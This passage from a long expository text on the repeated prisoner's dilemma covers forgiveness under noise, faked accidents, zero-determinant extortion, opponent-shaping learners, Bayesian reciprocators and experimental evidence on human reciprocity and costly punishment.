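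Win-stay lose-shift corrects both kinds of error but is weak against defectors. It cooperates with a permanent defector every second round, so the defector's payoff alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3. He would average the same by cooperating, and if δ is below 1 he does slightly better by defecting, because the 5 comes first. With these payoffs the strategy never quite deters defection, though it would if the payoff for mutual cooperation were slightly higher. Boerlijst and colleagues also note that win-stay lose-shift and generous tit-for-tat both do very poorly in a population of defectors, where contrite tit-for-tat does as well as the original tit-for-tat. They describe a modified win-stay lose-shift, Prudent Pavlov, that withstands both kinds of error and cannot be displaced by rare newcomers.

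The best way to repair cooperation also depends on the other players. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity, contrition and win-stay lose-shift when players sometimes make moves they did not intend. They found that generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, but that contrition restored cooperation faster among players who had.

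### What people do when moves can go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people at Harvard play a series of repeated games, each with a new partner. After each round, the chance of another was 7/8. In the main treatments, a computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's final move, not the one their partner had chosen. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment.

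When the benefit was 3, permanent defection was the only equilibrium, and subjects cooperated in 32% of rounds. In the other treatments cooperation could be an equilibrium, and the rates were 49%, 61% and 59%. (These figures, like those below, come from the last four games of each session, when subjects had some experience.)

Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency, which is continuing to cooperate after a partner's first defection, from forgiveness, which is returning to cooperation after having retaliated. To see whether noise encouraged either, they also ran the treatment with a benefit of 8 at lower error rates:

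| Chance of error | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Subjects were much more lenient when a defection might have been an accident, and many later gave this as their reason. This was sensible, because a partner who always means to cooperate has about a 66% chance of defecting by accident at least once in eight rounds, but only a 1 in 64 chance of doing so in both of two given consecutive rounds.

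Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which of 20 strategies the subjects were using. In the three treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, lenient strategies made up 60% to 63% of the total and tit-for-tat only 6% to 9%. The lenient ones included tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and versions of grim triggered only by two or three consecutive rounds with a defection. They found no sign of win-stay lose-shift, even in the treatment where it was an equilibrium. Between 14% and 23% of subjects always defected, and they earned less as a result. When the benefit was 8, always defecting had an expected payoff of about 21 points per game against this population, compared with about 30 for tit-for-two-tats.

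FORRT, an open-science group that keeps an atlas of replications, lists one replication of the experiment, a successful one by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

### Remembering more than one round

Tit-for-two-tats requires remembering two rounds, and the limit of 1/3 applies to players who remember only one. Glynatsi and colleagues worked out the limits for longer memories. They looked for *partner* strategies, which are never the first to defect and leave the other player nothing to gain by defecting.

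In a game where a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b, a player who remembers one round can forgive a defection with probability at most 1 − c/b. A player who remembers two rounds can cooperate with probability at most 1 − c/b after two defections, and at most 1 − c/(2b) after one defection and one cooperation, averaged over the two possible orders. If a player remembers n rounds and responds only to the number of defections, each remembered defection must lower the chance of cooperating by at least c/(nb). For example, if b is twice c and n is 10, the player can cooperate with probability at most 95% after one defection in the last ten rounds and at most 50% after ten.

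When a strategy remembers three rounds and can respond to the order of moves rather than only count them, checking it against constant defection and alternation is no longer enough. The opponent might also repeat a longer pattern, such as two defections followed by two cooperations.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the conditions let a player who counts over two rounds cooperate with probability up to 2/3 after one defection, compared with the earlier limit of 1/3. A longer memory spreads the punishment over more rounds without reducing the total. Under the earlier limit, Column has a 2/3 chance of retaliating in the round after Row defects. With the two-round memory, Column has a 1/3 chance of retaliating in each of two rounds, so the expected number of retaliations is still 2/3. Defecting gains Row 2 points and a retaliation costs him 3, so a lower expected number would make defection profitable.

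Tit-for-two-tats breaks this rule, since it never punishes an isolated defection.

Glynatsi and colleagues also simulated evolution in populations of 100 players, all of whom always defected at the start. Cooperation became common only when partner strategies became common. Longer memory increased cooperation among strategies that responded to the order of the other player's moves, but made almost no difference among strategies that only counted how often the other player had cooperated.

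### Faked accidents

If a player excuses accidents, a capable opponent may defect on purpose and pretend it was an accident. This works very well against tit-for-two-tats. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no real errors, Row can defect every other round without provoking retaliation from Column, who plays tit-for-two-tats. Row then averages 4 and Column 1.5.

The subjects at Harvard mostly missed this opportunity. A few reported cooperating at first and then defecting, in the hope that their partner would blame the computer. But Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that at most 2% of subjects in any treatment used this strategy and at most 1% used alternation, shares too low for their method to measure reliably. Exploiting lenient partners would have earned subjects slightly more. Defecting in the first round and then playing tit-for-two-tats would have earned 0.2% more than the best cooperative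 strategy when the benefit was 8, and 0.9% more when it was 5. When the benefit was 4, a similar strategy would have earned about 5% more. The subjects had only about eleven games in which to learn, so their behavior is weak evidence that abler opponents would miss the opportunity too.

One defence is to infer intent from the pattern of play, the problem Au and Nau (2006) pose in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* If an opponent has followed a clear rule so far, a single departure is probably an accident, while repeated departures suggest that he has changed his rule. This works best against predictable opponents. An opponent who knows about the test can defect at random, only slightly more often than accidents would explain, and a short game has too few moves to reveal this. But he gains little, because each extra defection earns him at most 2 points and too many would be detected.

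Under generous tit-for-tat, Row has no reason to fake an accident, because Column forgives a third of defections whatever caused them. Contrition gives him no reason either, because he has to accept retaliation to recover his standing, and he loses more from that than he gained by defecting. Forgiving whatever looks like an accident is dangerous, because Row can then make deliberate defections look like accidents.

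The highest safe rate of forgiveness also falls when future rounds count for less. With δ at 0.9, Row compares 5 + 0.9 × 3g with 3 + 0.9 × 3, and the limit drops from 33% to about 26%. At 2/3, the threshold for tit-for-tat, it reaches zero. Noise is the reason to forgive, but it lowers the limit too, because errors make Column's response depend less on what Row intends. In the game where b is twice c, the limit is 50% without errors and 33% if one move in eight goes wrong.

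Forgiving too rarely does less harm than forgiving too often. If Column forgives only 20% of defections in the original game, an accident leads to four retaliations on average instead of two, but Row would do better to cooperate every round than to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns it an average of 2.8.

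## Opponents who can model and steer a reciprocator

A player who passes off a defection as an accident exploits one feature of the other player's rule. A more capable opponent can choose her whole strategy based on how the other player will adapt to it. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a simple strategy can let her impose an unfair split in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Theorists had long assumed this was impossible.

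### Fixing the ratio of gains

In their example, Column remembers only the previous round and cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Chance that Column cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Column cooperated, Row defected | 1/2 |
| Column defected, Row cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose Row always cooperates. Column then cooperates with probability 11/13 if she cooperated last time and 7/26 if she defected. If x is the fraction of rounds in which she cooperates, then over a long game

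x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x),

which gives x = 7/11. Column gets 3 in those rounds and 5 in the rest, so she averages 41/11, or about 3.73. Row gets 3 in those rounds and nothing in the rest, so he averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Mutual defection would have given each of them 1. Column's surplus over that is 30/11 and Row's is 10/11, a ratio of 3 to 1.

The ratio is the same whatever Row does. Press and Dyson proved this by showing that the strategy makes a certain determinant zero, and so they called it a *zero-determinant* strategy. There is also a simpler way to see it. Let v(cc), v(cd), v(dc) and v(dd) be the fractions of rounds with each outcome, with Column's move first. Over a long game, it makes no difference to her rate of cooperation whether we start counting at the first round or the second. So

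v(cc) + v(cd) = (11/13)v(cc) + (1/2)v(cd) + (7/26)v(dc).

Multiplying by 26 and rearranging gives

−4v(cc) − 13v(cd) + 7v(dc) = 0.

Column's surplus minus three times Row's is 2 − 3×2 = −4 when both cooperate, −1 − 3×4 = −13 when only Column cooperates, 4 + 3×1 = 7 when only Row cooperates, and 0 when both defect. These are the same numbers as in the equation, so Column's average surplus must be exactly three times Row's. If Row always defects, both average surpluses are zero, so the relation holds trivially.

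Other probabilities produce other linear relations between the two averages. Tit-for-tat is a zero-determinant strategy with a factor of 1, since it forces the averages to be equal. Column can also fix Row's average at any value from 1 to 3. If she cooperates with probability 0.99, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 after the four outcomes in the table, he averages 2 whatever he does. She cannot fix her own average this way.

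A longer memory doesn't free Row from the relation, because the argument doesn't depend on his strategy. He might consult the last thousand rounds before each move, but Column responds only to the last one. Press and Dyson proved that some one-round strategy, which chooses moves with fixed probabilities for each outcome of the previous round, would give both players exactly the same average payoffs as his long-memory strategy. Memory may still help him work out what Column is doing.

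### Giving in and refusing

Row gets more by cooperating, even though Column gains three times as much from it as he does. Press and Dyson therefore expected a player who adjusts his behaviour to raise his own score to end up cooperating fully. They simulated such a player against an extortioner with a factor of 5. He started from constant defection and changed his strategy in small steps, and by the end of every run he was giving her the highest score she could get. They did not prove that this always happens.

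They contrast this player with one who has a *theory of mind*, meaning here that he credits Column with a strategy of her own and the ability to change it. He may refuse to cooperate in the hope that she will offer better terms. The repeated dilemma then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The cost of refusing depends on how much she demands:

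| Factor | Column's average if Row always cooperates | Row's average | Row's loss per round from refusing | Column's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.91 | 2.73 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 0.59 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 3.13 |

The greedier an extortioner is, the more she loses if Row refuses to go along, and the less Row loses by refusing. Suppose the extortion factor is 3, δ is 0.99, and Row defects until Column agrees to cooperate in every round. Ignoring the few rounds before play settles, he does better than by giving in at once if she agrees within about 80 rounds. Column does better by agreeing at once unless she expects him to give in within about 30. Row therefore has reason to hold out for longer than Column does.

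But his refusal influences Column only if she is watching and can still change her strategy. If she has set a program running and gone to lunch, as Press and Dyson put it, he loses 0.91 per round without changing what she does. She therefore gains by making herself unable to respond and letting him know it, as Cortez did when he burned his ships. Row's threat to refuse is also more believable if he resents unfair treatment enough to accept losses to resist it, because he would then refuse even with no prospect of better terms.

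### Winning matches and losing populations

Press and Dyson's result attracted much attention, and Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, complained of hype and misinterpretation. The word "dominate" in the title of Press and Dyson's paper is easy to misunderstand. An extortioner never does worse than her opponent in the long run, but another strategy might have earned her much more. Against tit-for-tat, which forces equal averages, her surplus can be three times Row's only if both are zero, so she gets 1 per round where a cooperator would have got 3.

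Always defecting also guarantees that a player never falls behind. *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wang and Lin, 2017) identifies which one-round strategies guarantee this. A player must never cooperate after mutual defection, and her probabilities of cooperating after being exploited and after exploiting her opponent must add up to at most 1. In the example they add up to 10/13. Wang and Lin also describe Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin's rerun of Axelrod's tournament, which added several zero-determinant strategies. An extortioner with a factor of 2 won more matches than any other entry except permanent defection, but only permanent defection had a lower average score.

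Extortioners do especially badly against each other. Neither ever cooperates after mutual defection, so once both have defected in the same round, both get 1 from then on. Suppose a population has 99 factor-3 extortioners and one player who always cooperates, and everyone plays everyone else. The cooperator averages 1.91. Each extortioner gets 3.73 from the cooperator but only 1 from each of the other 98 extortioners, for an average of about 1.03. If players tend to copy whoever scores best, they will start copying the cooperator.

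*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) makes the same point about the strategy that holds an opponent to 2. Against win-stay lose-shift, it gets about 2.45 and its opponent gets 2, so it wins every match. But it holds copies of itself to 2, whereas win-stay lose-shift gets 3 against its own copies and drives the coercive strategy to extinction from any starting mixture. Coercive players could do better by recognising and cooperating with each other. In one calculation, a coercive strategy with this ability displaces permanent defectors if it starts with more than 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

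### Generosity, partners and rivals

Column can also apply the linear relation to losses. Suppose she always cooperates if Row cooperated in the previous round. If he defected, she cooperates with probability 2/11 if she cooperated in that round and 4/11 if she defected. The same counting argument shows that her shortfall below 3 is always three times his. If Row always defects, he averages 2.23 and she averages 0.69. He would average 3 by always cooperating, so he has a reason to cooperate even though he can outscore her by defecting.

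In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) called such strategies generous and found that they replace extortion in evolving populations. For a game where cooperating has a fixed cost and gives the other player a fixed benefit, they calculated that the only zero-determinant strategies a rare newcomer cannot displace by scoring better are the moderately generous ones. In a population of 100, a player's shortfall must be larger than her opponent's but less than about twice as large, so the player in the last paragraph would be too generous. Stewart and Plotkin then let populations evolve among all one-round strategies. Except for very small ones, the populations spent more than 100 times as long near these moderately generous strategies as would be expected by chance.

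Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, organised these results around two aims. Partners, described in the previous section, aim for mutual cooperation, while rivals aim never to get less than the other player. Ethan Akin had called partners "good" strategies in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012). Generous tit-for-tat with g at or below 1/3 is a partner, and so are the generous zero-determinant strategies. Extortion and permanent defection are rivals. Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak conclude that only partners allow cooperation to evolve, because rivals end up defecting against each other. Even with partners, cooperation may come and go in cycles, since chance can help defectors return.

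A strategy can be both a partner and a rival. Tit-for-tat is both when there are no errors, because it reaches a payoff of 3 with any cooperative player and never falls behind in the long run. But two tit-for-tat players average only 2.25 when moves occasionally go wrong. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched exhaustively for strategies that are partners and rivals even with errors, and found some. They named one CAPRI after its five rules: cooperate, accept punishment, punish, recover, and in all other cases defect. It did very well in their evolutionary simulations. Cooperating with the other player is therefore compatible with outscoring him, as long as neither player insists on outscoring a cooperator.

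### Human opponents

People resist extortion, at least when they might be facing someone who can respond. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students each played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told whether their opponent was a person or a machine. Half of the students faced an extortioner and half a generous player. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, according to a later analysis of the data in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, so 10 cents correspond to one point here.

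The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortioners and 67.7% against generous players, although both kinds of program rewarded cooperation about equally. Over the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous player. The stronger extortioner, whose factor was 3, outscored its opponents but averaged only 1.92 points per round, about half what it would have earned against a fully cooperative player. The stronger generous program averaged 2.37 points. When students cooperated 10% less, the stronger extortioner lost 2.9 cents per round and they lost 1.1 cents.

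This could be punishment, or 60 rounds could have been too few for players to learn that cooperating earned them more. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested both explanations with 256 students and the stronger two of these programs. The experiment varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether the students knew that they were playing a computer. When students did not know, generosity earned more than extortion at both lengths. When they knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. Extortion earned more only when students knew and played 500 rounds, averaging 2.94 points per round against 2.26 for generosity. In the last 60 of those rounds, extortion averaged 3.13, more than a player gets from mutual cooperation.

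Time to learn was therefore not enough to make people give in; they also had to know that their opponent was a machine. A strategic account of refusal would predict roughly this, since holding out against a fixed program achieves nothing. But the result also fits the idea that people don't resent a machine as they would a person, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

People also try extortion. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that subjects succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation collapse.

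### Learners that shape other learners

Press and Dyson's extortioner works out her strategy in advance. A learning program can instead discover from experience how its behaviour changes what its opponent learns. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*.

Suppose Row cooperates at random in some fraction of rounds and gradually adjusts that fraction to raise his average. Column plays generous tit-for-tat, forgiving each defection with probability g. If g is 1/2, Row settles at cooperating half the time, and he averages about 3.13 while Column averages about 1.88. If g is 1/3, his average keeps rising until he cooperates in every round, and both get 3. Column can see the advantage of forgiving less only if she considers what Row will learn from it. If she takes his current rate of cooperation as fixed, she will decide to always defect. In Elster's terms, she would be treating a strategic situation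 as a parametric one.

When most learning algorithms play each other, each wrongly treats the other's strategy as constant. Column, for example, changes her strategy c to increase her expected payoff V(c, r), where r is Row's current strategy. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2018), she instead increases V(c, r + Δr), where Δr is the change expected from Row's next learning step. Δr depends on c, so Column takes into account how her strategy affects Row's learning. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners usually ended up defecting, while two of the new learners mostly arrived at something close to tit-for-tat.

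This method looks only a step or so ahead and assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both restrictions by treating the opponent's entire course of learning as one long game. The shaping program played that game many times and learned by trial and error how to steer the opponent. Against ordinary learners, it learned extortion without being programmed to use it. When two such programs learned together, they learned to cooperate.

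Meulemans and colleagues offer an explanation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024). An extortioner makes it profitable for the other player to cooperate more. When two extortioners are both still learning, each gives the other this incentive, so both can become more cooperative. Two of Press and Dyson's extortioners stay at a payoff of 1 each only because their strategies are fixed. The explanation depends on both programs being open to influence. A program that had stopped learning would have the same advantage as a player who fixes an extortionate strategy and leaves the other to adapt.

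### Inferring what kind of player the other is

Shaping programs use knowledge of an opponent to change him. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, used it to decide whom to help. Their model, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values its own payoff plus each other player's payoff multiplied by its degree of belief that the other player is a Bayesian Reciprocator too:

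U = own payoff + (belief) × (other's payoff).

Suppose Jonas follows this rule and can give up 1 to give Mira 3. He gives if three times his belief exceeds 1, which means his belief must be above 1/3. In the model, his belief starts at 50%, and the rest is divided among the other types the model considers, such as a selfish player, who values only her own payoff, and an altruist, who always values both players' payoffs equally. The model updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each move. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use an error rate of 2.5% in their basic simulations. At that rate, if Mira refuses once at the start, Jonas's belief falls to about 2% and he stops giving. If she gives, it rises to about 66%.

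If Jonas has already refused Mira, her refusal is harder to interpret, because a reciprocator would refuse him just as a selfish player would. He therefore has to consider what she believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that both players know they have seen the same events. Jonas can then work out Mira's beliefs from the moves they both observed and distinguish justified retaliation from selfishness, much as contrite tit-for-tat does by tracking whether each player is in good or bad standing.

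Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first tested the Bayesian Reciprocator on randomly generated games in which the number of options, the costs and the benefits varied. Tit-for-tat can't play such games, because no move is labelled as cooperation or defection. In populations of ten that also included selfish players and altruists, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type once each pair interacted at least three times. In games of nine rounds, it outcompeted selfish players as long as players made errors in carrying out fewer than about 30% of their moves. It also did well when players met only once but could watch each other's dealings with third parties, even when more than 20% of actions were errors. Errors of perception were more damaging, and selfish players took over when about 7.5% of observations were wrong, because players then formed different beliefs while assuming that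 they agreed.

In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator competed with strategies including tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, permanent defection and an extortioner with a factor of 2. It was the most common strategy for nearly every combination of game length, error rate and benefit tested. The older cooperative strategies broke down when more than 10% of moves went wrong, while the Bayesian Reciprocator was still the most common at two to three times that rate. It forgives a defection more readily from a player with a long cooperative record than from a new one, whereas generous tit-for-tat forgives both equally often.

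Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues seem to go too far in saying that nobody can fake this kind of cooperation without adopting it. Suppose that Jonas considers only reciprocators, altruists and selfish players, and that Mira alternates between giving and refusing, starting with a gift. Each refusal is as unlikely for a reciprocator as each gift is for a selfish player, so the two cancel out. His belief never falls below 50%, and he gives every time. If each can give up 1 point to give the other 3 in every round, Mira averages 2.5 points per round instead of the 2 she would get by always giving.

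Jonas could detect the trick if his list of possible types included players who alternate. In the simulations, the model's list always included every competing type from the start. A real opponent may not fit any listed type, particularly if she has studied the list.

### Where extortion still pays

A reciprocator can make extortion unprofitable without any theory of mind. If Row plays generous tit-for-tat with g at 1/3, the factor-3 extortioner averages 2.62, less than the 3 she would get by cooperating. But Row averages only 1.54. If he can tell that she will never change, he should cooperate in every round and get 1.91. If he can tell that she may still change in response to his play, he may do better to hold out until she offers him 3. Modeling her helps him choose between these responses, but it also lets her steer him, because giving in to fixed strategies gives opponents a reason to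 adopt one.

An opponent who cares about finishing ahead may also accept 2.62 instead of 3. The experiment in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* offered a bonus for outscoring the other player, and extortioners then resisted attempts to discipline them.

Unequal power has a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group could replace a partner, so partners who resisted extortion risked being replaced. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the others, and their partners' average fell from 22.1 cents to 16.1.

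## Reciprocity as a motive as well as a calculation

Many people reciprocate even when they can gain nothing from it later, whereas a player who reciprocates only for future gain would stop. Economists have shown this with games that strangers play once, anonymously and for money, so that players cannot benefit from a later round or a better reputation.

### Paying to punish

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. A responder who cared only about money would accept a penny, and a proposer who knew this would offer only that. Since Werner Güth and colleagues first ran the game in 1982, proposers have typically offered 40% to 50% of the sum, and responders have rejected about half of the offers below 20%.

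Fair offers alone are weak evidence that reciprocity is a motive. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, points out that a selfish proposer may make a fair offer because he fears rejection. Rejections are better evidence, since the responder gives up money and has no later round in which to recover it. But she may not be rejecting the offer for anyone else's benefit. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, found that extraordinarily altruistic adults rejected unfair offers no more often than other people did.

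In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published an experiment in which punishment could benefit people other than the punisher. Players in groups of four received 20 units each and could put any number of them into a common pot. Each unit in the pot paid 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6. If all four contributed everything, each finished with 32. If one kept his 20 units and the others contributed theirs, he finished with 44 and they finished with 24 each. In half of the rounds, players could then pay to punish each other, and each unit spent took 3 from the target. Spending four units on punishment would cancel the 12 that the free rider gained by not contributing, but each of the other three would rather someone else paid for it.

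In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, everyone played six rounds with punishment and six without, and nobody met the same person twice. The mathematician Sigmund (2007) reports that contributions fell when players could not punish and rose quickly towards 100% when they could. The punishers knew that only strangers would benefit if a free rider reformed. Fehr and Gächter concluded that anger at free riders was the immediate cause of the punishment.

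*Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018) reports that people who tend not to contribute punish about as much as cooperators do, and that their anger affects their punishing in a similar way. The experiments also showed no connection between a person's willingness to return kindness and their willingness to pay to punish unkindness. Returning good for good and returning harm for harm may therefore be separate motives, though theorists have called both reciprocity.

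### Rabin's fairness equilibrium

Rabin built a model in which players care about each other's intentions as well as their own payoffs. Row's kindness to Column depends on what he could have given her, taking as fixed what he believes she is doing:

kindness = (payoff he gives her − equitable payoff) / (highest − lowest payoff he could give her).

The equitable payoff is halfway between the most and the least he could give her, leaving out wasteful options that would make one of them worse off and neither better off. Row then maximizes

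own payoff + (Column's kindness to him) × (1 + his kindness to her).

An agent gains by returning kindness when he thinks another is being kind to him, and by hurting the other when he thinks they are being unkind.

The payoffs here are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, each multiplied by X, the size of the stakes. If Column cooperates, Row can give her 3X by cooperating or nothing by defecting. The equitable payoff is 1.5X, so his kindness is +1/2 if he cooperates and −1/2 if he defects. If Column defects, he can give her 5X by cooperating or X by defecting, and his kindness is again +1/2 or −1/2. The same holds for her kindness to him.

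| What Row believes | Value to Row of cooperating | Value to Row of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Column cooperates and expects him to cooperate | 3X + ½ × 1½ = 3X + ¾ | 5X + ½ × ½ = 5X + ¼ |
| Column defects and expects him to defect | 0 − ½ × 1½ = −¾ | X − ½ × ½ = X − ¼ |

In the first case, cooperating is at least as good as long as X is no more than 1/4. In the second, defecting is better whatever X is. With small stakes, then, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of a single round, and Rabin calls them *fairness equilibria*. With larger stakes, only mutual defection remains. (Rabin gives no units for X, so the model cannot tell us how many dollars 1/4 is.)

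Plain altruism would not produce this pair of equilibria. If Column cooperates, Row gives up 2 points by cooperating, and she gains 3. If she defects, he gives up only 1 point by cooperating, and she gains 4. An altruist willing to make the first sacrifice would be even more willing to make the second, so he would cooperate with defectors too.

Beliefs have to enter the payoffs because the same act can be friendly or hostile, depending on what the person expects the other to do. Suppose a couple want to spend the evening together, but he prefers the opera and she prefers a boxing match. She goes to the boxing. If she expected him there, she was trying to meet him, but if she expected him at the opera, she gave up an evening together to spoil his. Kindness also requires a choice. In Rabin's model, if somebody forces Column to cooperate, she isn't being kind, so Row has no kindness to return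 and he defects.

The measure leaves out how much the giver gave up. Katz and Tomasello (2026), in *It's the cost that counts!*, found that when two people gave the same gift, children of six and seven, but not younger ones, preferred to reward the one who valued it more.

### The paradox of trust

Rabin's model has a more serious difficulty with cases like the two houses. Suppose Jonas can either build Mira's house first or do nothing, which leaves both neighbours with 0. If he builds and she helps him in return, each gets 1. If she stays at home instead, he gets −1 and she gets 3. *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory* (Isoni and Sugden, 2018) uses a game with these payoffs to show that Rabin's model cannot explain trust that both sides honour.

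If Jonas is certain that Mira will help him, he believes that they will each get 1 if he builds her house and 0 if he doesn't. Building it is better for him, and he would have to be spiteful to refuse, so he is not being kind. Mira knows this. Since she has no kindness to repay, she maximizes her own payoff and stays at home. Jonas's certainty that she will help therefore leaves her with no reason to do so. Rabin noticed this problem and suggested that people may also want to reward trust.

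Isoni and Sugden give the example of an employer who pays more than he has to, expecting his workers to put in extra effort. A worker might think that he raised her wages to increase his profits, and that she may as well be selfish too. Isoni and Sugden find this attitude quite believable, so they treat the paradox as a discovery about kindness rather than a fault in the model.

The economists Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger had proposed a repair that sets the benchmark for kindness without regard to what Jonas believes, so his work counts as kind because Mira *could* have exploited it. Isoni and Sugden object that this gives strange results. If the payoffs from Mira staying at home were 0.5 for Jonas and −0.5 for her, she would have no reason to stay at home, yet his work would still count as kind. If they were instead 0.5 for each of them, his work would stop counting as kind,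 though she would still choose to help and his own payoffs would be the same as before. It is hard to see why improving an option she will never take should make him less deserving.

They propose that trust involves *reciprocal cooperation*, in which each person does their part in an arrangement that benefits both, provided the other does too. Mira helps because Jonas has done his part, even though he expected to gain by it. They adapt Sugden's 1984 model, in which people ask what contribution would be best for them if everyone had to contribute the same amount, and then feel obliged to give that much as long as the others do. Mira would rather both worked than neither, so once Jonas has worked, she is obliged to work too.

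Some evidence supports them. In a survey experiment, *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness* (2025), people rated from 1 to 7 how inclined they would be to repay a favour. They averaged 6.44 when the helper meant well and 5.76 when the helper had a selfish motive. Good intentions made a difference, as Rabin would expect, but people were still strongly inclined to repay help that was not kind in his sense. The favours were imagined, though, and people may act differently when a favour is real.

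### Where the motive comes from

The biologist Robert Trivers explained in 1971 how natural selection could favour helping unrelated individuals. His example was a drowning man who has a one-half chance of dying if nobody helps, and a rescuer who runs a one-in-twenty risk by jumping in. If the man later returns the favour, each has swapped a one-half risk of death for a total risk of about one in ten. Trivers called this *reciprocal altruism*. He argued that gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats evolved because they regulate such exchanges. On this account, a person may act on these feelings without calculating any benefit, even though the feelings evolved because they benefited his ancestors.

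Around 2000, a group of scholars that included Fehr, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Robert Boyd argued that this explanation was incomplete. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* describes their case. *Strong reciprocity* is a disposition to make personal sacrifices to reward cooperators and punish norm violators, even when no repayment can follow. They held that reciprocal altruism does not explain such behaviour among strangers who will never meet again. Gintis added that reciprocal altruism fails when a group most needs cooperation, such as in a famine or a war. The group may not survive, so δ falls and self-interested members stop cooperating. Groups with enough strong reciprocators would survive such crises more often, which could spread the disposition even though it disadvantages the individual.

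Trivers and others replied that people's instincts are poorly suited to laboratory experiments. Our ancestors lived in small groups where they could rarely be sure that an encounter was the last or that nobody would hear of it. With the payoffs used here and δ at 0.9, defecting against a grim player gains 2 if the encounter is the last, but loses 16 if it isn't. Someone who can't tell which is the case should cooperate whenever the chance of further rounds is at least one in nine. Evolution could therefore have produced a habit of cooperating that persists in experiments even when defecting would gain more.

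Defenders of strong reciprocity answer that people do distinguish one-off encounters from repeated ones. They cooperate more when they may meet again, as Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey also found, and subjects have paid to reward and punish strangers when the stakes approached three months' income. This evidence weakens the claim that reciprocity is a blind habit, though it does not refute a milder version in which people adjust to the situation but not quite enough.

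### Do people punish outside the laboratory?

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that experiments show people are willing to pay to punish but not that such punishment sustains cooperation in ordinary life. In the small societies that anthropologists describe, people mostly deal with offenders through gossip, ridicule and avoidance, which place little burden on those who use them. They usually impose harsher punishments together, so no one bears the burden alone.

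His critics replied that an effective threat rarely has to be carried out, so punishment could be important but hard to observe. This is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. Others accepted that real punishment is often collective and built this into the theory. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) had groups of ten students play a public goods game in which punishment worked better when more people joined in. Each group passed advice or some of its members on to the next, and coordinated punishment of defectors developed over these "generations".

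Another objection is that people also punish cooperators. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the public goods game in 16 cities. Players in some cities punished only low contributors, while players in others punished high contributors just as much, and punishment sometimes failed to increase cooperation. This *antisocial punishment* was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against behavior like tax evasion. Researchers who believe in strong reciprocity take this to show that culture shapes whom people want to punish. That seems right, but it means that the willingness to punish does not by itself explain cooperation.

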